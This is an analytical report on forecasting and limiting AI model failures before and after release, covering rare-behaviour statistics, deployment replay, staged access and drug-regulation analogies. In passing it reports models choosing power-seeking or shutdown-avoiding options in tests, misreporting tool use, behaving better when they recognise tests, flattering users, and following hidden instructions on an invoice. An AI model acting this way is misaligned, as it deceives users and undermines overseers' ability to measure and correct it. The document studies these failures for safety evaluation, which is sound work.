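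1. Take a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores: log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability.

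The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 10,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60, so the developer would have a warning even if none of its tests had produced the behaviour.

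Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries per substance, so the researchers could compare forecasts from small samples with results from much larger ones. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes much less work than reading thousands of replies. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

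| What they forecast | Typical error of their method | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| The highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| The share of queries that often produce the behaviour | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| The chance of at least one harmful reply among up to 500,000 queries, forecast from 1,000 | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

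These factors are converted from average errors on a logarithmic scale, and a few very large misses probably inflate them. In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles downstream integrations. The researchers had a model write 100,000 system prompts of the kind a downstream provider might give an assistant for sales, business or medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under these prompts, to see which prompts led it to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. From at most 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of a bad choice among up to 90,000, with an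 average error of five percentage points. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not.

In principle, a developer could test 1,000 customers' instructions and estimate the worst result among 90,000 customers. But the experiment used invented instructions and gave the model no tools. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also be a poor guide to what it does in a real product.

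The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where the distributions differ, though they acknowledge that adversaries adapt and that people may use models in new settings. They suggest drawing the test set from past usage or a small trial. They also propose applying the method during deployment to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk.

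### How much the wording matters

Estimating elicitation probabilities by brute force takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling instead. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more readily, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain reply, each occurrence of that reply counts as only a thousandth of one. The results matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

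They also showed that asking each question only once can miss most of the questions a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when they asked each question once. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

Rewording the questions had an even larger effect. Phi-4, another small model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" harmfully. None of the 25 rewordings was meant as an attack, but the worst, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", raised the chance to 19%.

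Downstream providers change the wording of prompts all the time. A start-up's software may put a user's question into a template, add a customer record and translate the result. The product's failure rate could then differ by several orders of magnitude from the rate measured on the question alone. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst cases among unseen rewordings from a 30% sample of all the rewordings. But the sample and the unseen rewordings came from the same source, and the experiments covered single questions rather than long conversations or agents.

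In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (September 2026) describe a method that needs no access to a model's internals. They searched for prompts that make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and could estimate the probability of such answers with as few as 200 tests. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built with a second model. Changing that distribution substantially changed the estimates, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in actual use. An outsider could use the method to compare two models, but not to predict how often either will fail in a hospital.

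### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI makes its tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. Some of its researchers wrote about these "production evaluations" in December 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the approach on a larger scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations between ChatGPT users and an existing model, removed the model's last reply, and had the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the results of a tool. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

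They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total, from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at how the released model behaved, but they had improved their simulation after the release, so the final forecasts did not strictly precede it. For three earlier models, they worked retrospectively.

The replay predicted large changes well. Among kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, it correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which contain difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, did so in seven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the replay's typical error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or about 7.

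The replay also avoided a common problem with tests, which is that models can recognise them and may behave better as a result. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99 to 100% of the conventional tests.

For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues found that the replay had no overall advantage over assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The replay's estimate was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds. Among the kinds whose frequency changed by at least half, it was closer for eight of 11. The replay also beat the estimates from the usual tests for six of nine kinds, but the researchers corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat that result as confirmed.

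A developer does not know in advance which rates will change, so it can't choose to trust the replay only for those. Still, the replay sometimes predicts a change, which is impossible if the developer simply assumes that nothing will change.

### What the replay missed

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The previous model did this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The replay predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

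Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to the simulation, which did not reproduce ChatGPT's tools and software exactly. Changes in what users asked mattered less. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for a developer that tests its own product, because it can improve the copy. But these were successive models in the same chat service, and the researchers caution that the results are not evidence that forecasts will stay accurate after a sudden change in a model's affordances, such as a new kind of tool.

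According to OpenAI, the replay also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to adversarial testing, not a replacement for it.

The main forecasts also excluded conversations with attached files and traffic from the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Like Clio's published results, they leave out the products other companies build. A test based on them could detect that a new model lies more often about its tools in ChatGPT, but would not show what the model does with an invoice in the bill-paying assistant.

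Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects. A test that let an unreleased model send real payments could itself cause harm. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. A third model, shown a real run and a simulated one, at first mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code from that moment, past tool responses and read-only access to outside services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the runs were indistinguishable.

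A developer could test the bill-paying assistant in the same way, with copies of invoice pages and a simulated bank account. But OpenAI had its employees' code and tool records, and the developer wouldn't have the start-up's. Without the start-up's cooperation, the developer would have to guess how the payment system responds when, for example, a transfer exceeds the limit.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the most recent conversations give the best forecasts, so a developer that keeps API records for only 30 days might still have enough data. But if a customer allows no data retention, the developer has no conversations from that customer to replay.

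Outside evaluators can try the method on public data. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. So people's ordinary chats seem to have changed slowly enough for old ones to remain useful. The researchers did not check whether this holds for agents, and OpenClaw's first months suggest that it might not.

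### Whether safety is a property of the model

All these methods estimate how often a model misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that this is often the wrong question. Their main example is a phishing email, which tries to trick its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any message about an urgent deadline, and the danger lies in the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They make the same point about disinformation, noting that someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

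They concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They also considered it much easier to monitor accounts than to build safety into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together and may have evidence of a real attack. The spam network that Anthropic found fits this view well, because each of its requests was harmless on its own. But they admitted there was no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

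Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. They allow exceptions even for misuse. Some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so a developer can sensibly train a model to refuse it and test whether it does.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. A developer can also measure some dangerous abilities without knowing who will use the model or how. If a model can plan and carry out a cyber-attack in a laboratory with common tools, someone can build a product in which it does the same. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this kind of work "upstream" safety. It covers dangers that do not depend on one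 application, such as a model's ability to escape human control. "Downstream" safety is the traditional engineering approach of assessing a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they want testers to measure what the latest models enable attackers to do and to give early warning. Their doubts about biological weapons also depend on measurement. They wrote that the relevant information was already on the internet and that laboratory work was the hard part. A tester can find out whether a model helps with that work, and the answer may change with each new model.

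A single success in a test before release proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers chose poor tools or instructions. Even when a test finds an ability, it doesn't show whether attackers can get the model to use it, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign, or how often they will.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about cases such as the talking toy bear, because testing the model on its own cannot show whether the toy is safe. They give much less reason to skip tests for the most dangerous abilities, because developers need to know what a model can do before deciding who gets access to it.

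### Familiar and new integrations

Usage data helps most when the next model will go into products that already exist. Once the bill-paying assistant has run for a few months, the developer knows what invoices look like, which tools the model calls and where it stalls. With the start-up's permission, it could replay those tasks with the next model, count the mistaken payments and estimate how often rarer ones would occur with the method of Jones and colleagues. Replaying the tasks would also be a practical way for a signatory to comply with Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which requires tests to match known integrations.

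None of this would have helped in March, before the assistant existed. Chatbot conversations contain no payment accounts, so replaying a million of them, or even more, would not show what the model does with an account. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about rare dangers that come with new affordances. Even statistical methods that focus on rare cases will miss a behaviour that old conversations do not bring out.

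However, many apparently new products combine familiar parts, as OpenClaw did. A tester can build such combinations from existing records and simulated tools, and give the model more access than any current customer does. The failure rate in these tests would not predict the rate in actual use, because nobody would know how often people will use the combination or what they will ask of it. But if the model sends simulated money to a thief in three of 100 runs, the developer has found a fault it can correct before release.

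If nobody has imagined a kind of product, the developer has no records of its use to replay and cannot build a test for it. The developer can learn about the product only once someone is using it, and mainly has to choose how many people to give access at first.

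## Limiting access first: GPT-3 application review and the restricted releases of 2026

A developer that first gives a model to a few customers can watch real integrations while any fault would affect only a few people. OpenAI did this in 2020 with GPT-3, the language model behind its first commercial product. For more than two years, it also approved each customer's application before launch. It then stopped requiring approval and relied on monitoring instead, which is probably the closest thing to a trial of whether monitoring can replace approval.

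### What a company had to submit

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 as a private beta and reviewed every proposed application before it went live. Reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. They were most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. Developers could make these applications safer by, for example, having a person check the output, filtering it or limiting its length.

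An application counted as live once it served more than five people, even if they were the company's own staff, according to Packt's *Going live*, part of a GPT-3 handbook. A company that launched without approval could lose its access immediately.

On OpenAI's review form, applicants described their product, its users and its safeguards, and gave the maximum length of inputs and outputs. They also had to supply a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI usually replied within two business days. In a forum thread, *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples*, an OpenAI employee said that the review was mainly about safety and that the company tried to tell rejected applicants what to change.

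By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes how, alongside the reviews, the company monitored for misuse and had testers attack customers' applications to find weaknesses.

If the bill-paying start-up had faced such a review, the developer would have known before launch that the assistant could spend €500 without asking. In the example, an engineer learned this from the traffic in July. But a two-minute video would probably not have shown that the model obeys hidden text on an invoice.

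### Why OpenAI stopped approving applications

OpenAI relaxed its rules in stages. In November 2021 it abolished the waiting list for the API, crediting better safeguards, but it still reviewed applications before they went live (OpenAI, 2021). From 25 October 2022 companies could launch as soon as they had submitted their application, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). The new, shorter form still required a description and a video, and companies had to confirm that they were following the rules and sending an identifier for each end user. The identifier would help OpenAI trace a violation to one person within an application.

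Two weeks later, on 9 November, OpenAI also stopped requiring developers to register their applications. It would now look for violations using both automated and manual methods. A customer copied the notice into another forum thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. OpenAI wrote in the notice that it believed the change would prevent misuse more effectively and that it wanted to reduce "up-front friction for developers".

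The first reason was plausible. In March 2022, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Few of these people would have described their plans on an application form.

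OpenAI also limited the length of GPT-3's output because it feared long, misleading articles. When it studied longer texts with a small number of customers, it found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules, and it came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger. Output length, which reviewers had been recording, mattered less than OpenAI had assumed. But OpenAI still required approval for every application when it learned this, so the finding supports cautious trials with real customers more than it supports ending the reviews.

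The number of applications may have mattered too, although OpenAI did not give it as a reason. If 100,000 companies applied in a year and each application took an hour to review, OpenAI would need about 60 full-time reviewers, and more if it reviewed each product again whenever it changed. A large company could afford that, but its customers would still have to wait.

### Whether monitoring did better

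OpenAI does not appear to have published misuse rates from before and after November 2022. Even if it had, comparing them would be difficult, because OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after ending registration and soon had far more users, who wanted different things. A fairer trial would have kept the review for a random half of new applications and compared violations per million requests between the two halves.

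Later changes to OpenAI's rules provide only indirect evidence. Dataconomy's *No ID, no AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in April 2025, linked to its advanced models, because "a small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its rules. The checks identify the customer but do not examine the product. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give others direct access to its models. An ordinary company can still build a model into its product without approval.

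The case of the talking bear Kumma is the best argument for the old review. Under that review, FoloToy would have had to name its end users, so OpenAI would have known that the toy was for young children before anyone bought one. The video alone might not have helped, since the bear's safeguards mostly failed in long conversations. But a reviewer who knew that children would use the product could have requested a longer test.

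Application review would have helped much less in the other cases. The Claude Code attackers lied to the model about who they were and would presumably have lied on a form too. Most people who installed OpenClaw ran a copy just for themselves, so they would not have reached the five-user limit. Review works best with honest companies that have underestimated a risk, and monitoring is still necessary for everyone else.

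### Claude Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because it already knew of a danger. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes the decision not to release the model generally to the large increase in its capabilities. The main concern was its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The restriction was therefore a response to testing before release, and Anthropic could hardly have chosen suitable partners without that testing.

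On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They were to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source projects before attackers had comparable tools.

Partners would share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days. The announcement mentions no requirement for partners to tell Anthropic when the model misbehaves, though their contracts may include one. The project's stated purpose was to find faults in software, so anything it revealed about faults in the model was a by-product.

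On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic also learned that finding flaws was now easier than fixing them. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A test before release could have measured the model's accuracy on known flaws, but not how many reports the maintainers could handle.

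Outsiders had trouble checking these results because Anthropic withheld details of unrepaired flaws. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was simply asking for trust. Withholding such details is normal practice in security, but it left Anthropic and its partners best able to judge the first stage.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed 97 fixes in June among 1,596 flaws disclosed to maintainers. Five months into the project, VulnCheck (2026), a security company, counted 202 fixes among the 26,153 findings that Anthropic claimed. The share is low partly because many of those findings had not yet been sent to a maintainer. Still, the restricted stage was meant to give defenders a head start, and they had made little use of it.

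### What decided the wider release

Anthropic first widened access by adding partners. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, many in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. It chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before gaining access. Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general release.

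One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as the company's first model of this class for general use. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions on cyber tasks. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it now judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Under these safeguards, separate AI systems detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

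Anthropic mostly cites tests as evidence for this judgement. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of defeating the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic does not cite anything its partners observed as the reason for opening access. Ordinary use may still have contributed, because the company had planned in April to try its new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. That would be a sensible use of staged release, since real users would encounter the safeguards before they had access to the most capable model.

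The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both new models, and Anthropic did so. It has since restored access. So a developer that runs its own models can withdraw them from everyone at once, even for reasons unrelated to a fault.

Limited access can also fail to keep outsiders out. In April, outsiders had reportedly been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it (Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026)). By October, Anthropic had replaced its list of partners with an application system. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, with existing Glasswing members moving to one of them. This system is closer to OpenAI's old application review, except that applicants seek permission for a kind of work rather than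 for each product.

### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first stage for GPT-6 Astra was much shorter. By 1 September 2026, the company had concluded that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began the rollout on 3 September. According to its launch announcement, a limited set of organisations received Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

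OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for security work. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that customers need separate approval for the programme's specialised models, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, which they may use for authorised attacks on systems and similar work. Customers who want the strongest cyber features therefore have to explain their intended use in advance, as every GPT-3 customer once did.

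OpenAI does not appear to have published what it asked Astra's first users to report, what it learned from them or what result would have delayed the wider release. It could have stopped the rollout if something had gone badly wrong, but it announced the timetable on the first day, so the wider release did not depend on any particular finding. A few days would be enough to notice a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, but might not be enough to detect misuse as well hidden as the espionage campaign.

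### Limited access under the Code

Measure 5.1 of the EU Code of Practice lists staged access as an example of a safeguard. A signatory can restrict its API to vetted users, widen access gradually based on post-market monitoring, or withhold the weights at first.

This wording suggests that a model given only to vetted users is already on the market, because post-market monitoring begins only once a model is on the market. The AI Act also supports this reading. Under its definition, a company makes a model available when it commercially supplies the model for others in the Union to use or distribute, even free of charge, and the definition sets no minimum number of customers. Under the Commission's guidelines, API access counts too. The full assessment is therefore probably due before the first European partner starts using the model in its business.

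Anthropic would have a weak case for calling Mythos Preview testing, which Article 2(8) exempts until a model is on the market. It gave partners free credits at first, but it had already set prices for later use, and the partners were scanning the software they depend on. But if a developer limited a preview to customers outside the Union, it could learn from American companies for two months and finish its European assessment afterwards without breaching the Act.

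Expanding access from 50 organisations to millions of people could be a material change under the Code, which would require a further assessment. Because the developer makes this change deliberately, it would have to do the assessment before widening access. The Code does not specify how long each stage of a release should last or how much monitoring is enough.

### How a small first stage reduces harm

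One reason OpenAI gave for using an API in 2020 was that it could not easily foresee what customers would build, so it preferred to broaden access over time. In 2022 it added that small releases let it learn about problems before they grow. This is a good argument for gradual release, but a smaller release does not necessarily let a developer detect a fault after fewer harmful events.

If monitoring catches 5% of harmful failures, the developer should expect 20 of them by the first detection, regardless of how many users it has. Having fewer users only makes the failures take longer to occur. If the model fails once in a million requests and each user sends 20 requests a day, 10 million users would produce 200 failures a day, while 10,000 users would produce one every five days.

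The benefit of a small stage comes after detection. If the developer needs two days to correct the fault, the large release produces about 400 more failures in that time, while the small one will probably produce none. Limited access also lets staff look more closely. If they catch half of the failures by talking to every customer, they should expect to notice the second failure, after about ten days.

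The calculation also shows why the length of the stage matters. If the developer opens access to everyone after five days, about one failure will have occurred, and the developer will have had a 5% chance of detecting any. If it detected none, it will discover the fault during the large release, as it would have without a first stage.

### Who goes first, and for how long

Early partners are rarely typical customers. The Glasswing partners had professional security teams and strong reasons to be careful, and they were using the model to find flaws. Their experience is little guide to what would happen at a small firm that gives the same model access to its payment account and forgets to set a limit. Anthropic could have learned more about ordinary accidents from a random sample of customers, but that sample might also have included attackers.

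A developer can partly avoid this conflict by giving vetted specialists access to the dangerous abilities and offering a version without those abilities to a random sample of ordinary customers, including some in hospitals and schools. Fable 5 and Astra both had a restricted version and a public one, but neither company appears to have chosen the early users of its public version at random.

Commercial pressure is harder to avoid. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards also blocked harmless requests. It accepted a worse product for biologists and security staff in return for an earlier launch. It had also changed its public assessment of those safeguards in a week. The new assessment may well have been correct, but without a published standard for "robust enough", outsiders can't tell whether the company changed it because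 of new evidence or because it was impatient to launch.

Competitors also shorten the time for which restricting access is useful. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. That is a reason to help defenders quickly, but it does not show that more people need the model itself. A developer could better resist pressure to widen access if it announced its conditions in advance, such as a minimum number of requests, a completed review of every reported failure and an earliest date.

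These conditions would matter most to a developer that intends to publish a model's weights. It can offer the model through an API first and learn much about the products honest customers build. But even a year without incidents on the API would not show what people will do with copies whose safeguards they have removed. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot go back to API-only access.

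## What medicines regulation shows about evidence gathered after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review a new medicine's trials before a company can sell it, and the agency keeps gathering evidence after approval. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a toxic solvent that nobody had tested, killed more than 100 people. Complaints from the public had come too late, and Congress introduced the review before sale the following year, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). Since then, the FDA has sometimes accepted weaker evidence at first in return for more later. A model developer that wanted to test less and monitor more would be asking for a similar arrangement.

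### Why trials miss some harms

The last stage of trials before approval involves up to 3,000 volunteers and lasts one to four years. Most trials enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Drug Discovery Trends' *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval*. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers a certain injury can't rule out that the drug injures one patient in 1,000, which could mean 1,000 injuries if a million people then take it. The company would need about 30,000 patients to lower that bound to one in 10,000, and a multi-stage trial can already cost tens of millions of dollars.

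Even a trial of that size would miss a harm that takes longer than the trial to develop. It would also reveal little about people the company did not enrol. Trials often leave out pregnant women, very old people and people with several illnesses, who may be taking many other medicines. A patient on eight other drugs is a little like an unusual integration of a model, because the drug is the same but nobody has tried it in that combination.

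### How often problems appear after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 safety events, which included withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications. These events affected 71 of the medicines (32%), and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

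Only three of the events were withdrawals. Bextra and Zelnorm posed cardiovascular risks, and Raptiva increased the risk of a rare, fatal brain infection. In the other cases, the FDA warned doctors and patients but left the medicine on sale. The figures cover only problems on which the FDA acted, so they don't measure how many it missed. Someone may also have suspected a problem well before the 4.2 years had passed.

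Events were 2.2 times as frequent among medicines with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on less complete evidence, and 1.9 times as frequent among medicines that it approved close to its deadline. Medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many events as the rest, so haste may not be the cause. Perhaps the FDA clears easy cases quickly and needs most of the available time for difficult ones.

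A newer study produced a higher figure. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took a safety action on 36 of them (69%), at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions added ordinary warnings to the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would qualify under Downing and colleagues' narrower definition, so the new figure doesn't show that approvals have become less safe.

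Mooghali and colleagues also found that the FDA took safety actions on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. They suggest that looking actively for harm makes it easier to find. That is plausible, but the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses where it already expected safety problems.

Companies may learn little from the data they are required to collect. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 such studies. Of these, 22 measured effectiveness, and none had results that differed significantly from those of the earlier trials. The studies had no comparison groups, so they could show how many patients fell ill but not whether patients on another treatment would have fared better.

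### Voluntary reports and health records

Regulators learn about many side effects from doctors and patients who choose to report them. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with side effects found through more intensive data collection. A median of 94% had gone unreported. Doctors in general practice reported serious reactions more often, but still failed to report 80% of them. In most of the hospital studies that looked at serious reactions separately, the median was 95%.

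Even extreme harm often goes unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, is hard to overlook, yet Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Someone had presumably treated these patients, so the information existed but did not reach the regulator. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals knew and thought about reporting.

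A regulator could estimate the number of cases by scaling up the reports only if under-reporting were constant. In the middle half of the results that Hazell and Shakir collected, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so a hundred reports could represent about 560 cases or 5,000. The regulator also needs to know how many people took the drug. For two eye medicines, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, divided the number of reports by the number of standard daily doses sold. They then compared the result with the rate in a study that had actively looked for side effects.

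Active surveillance avoids much of this difficulty by searching electronic records that doctors and insurers already keep, as the FDA does through its Sentinel system. Suppose 100,000 patients take a new painkiller and 100,000 similar patients take an old one. Over a year, 200 people in the first group have a heart attack and 100 in the second. A doctor who treats one of these heart attacks has little reason to blame the painkiller, because elderly patients have heart attacks anyway. If doctors reported the usual 6%, the regulator would receive 12 reports about the new drug and might not see a problem. A search of the records would show that heart attacks were twice as common among patients taking it.

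Records can mislead too. If doctors gave the new painkiller mainly to patients whose hearts were already weak, the drug would look dangerous even if it were harmless. Analysts also usually have to choose which illnesses to compare, so a side effect that nobody thought of may first appear in a doctor's report. The FDA describes Sentinel as an addition to its other tools, not a replacement for them.

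### Approval now, confirmation later

Accelerated approval is the clearest case of a regulator accepting less evidence before a drug is sold. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a white paper from an institute that assesses the value of medicines, sets out the terms. The drug must be for a serious condition. The company may rely on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. In return, the company must run further trials to confirm the benefit.

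Companies often deliver these trials late. Deshmukh and colleagues examined 177 required trials for 140 newly approved uses between 2012 and 2021, as HCPLive reports. Eglovitch (2023) reports in *Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* that more than half of the trials missed their deadline and the companies faced few consequences. Data up to August 2025 in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* show that 18 of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States were past their deadline. A July 2026 study found that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. But that study covered follow-up studies of every kind, and a company can complete a study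 years after it was due.

Disappointing results also tend to take longer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials showing a high benefit finished after a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others. This may simply be because a large benefit shows up sooner, but patients still spend the longest time taking the drugs that help least. Among 23 cancer drug approvals that were withdrawn, withdrawal took five years on average and ten at the longest.

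The later evidence can also be weaker than people might expect from the arrangement. AJMC's *Concerns persist over reliance on surrogate endpoints in FDA accelerated approvals* describes a study of non-cancer drugs. The FDA had converted 19 accelerated approvals into regular ones, but ten still relied on substitute measures, and seven used the same measure as the original approval.

Still, companies had confirmed 60% of the 291 accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2025, while 26% were pending and 14% had ended in withdrawal, according to *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*. The study's conference abstract reports that only about 2% of all the approvals were withdrawn over safety concerns and 8% for lack of benefit.

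The FDA has postponed a test here rather than replaced it with monitoring, because the company still owes another trial. The FDA has also mainly relaxed its demand for proof of benefit rather than safety. For the cancer and blood drugs it approved this way, safety data covered on average twice as many patients as data on benefit, according to FDA staff in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*. The patients who bear the uncertainty are seriously ill and may gain from getting the drug early. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* notes that some of them accept the uncertainty while others would prefer to wait for better evidence. Patients whose hospital drafts letters with an AI model usually don't get to make that choice.

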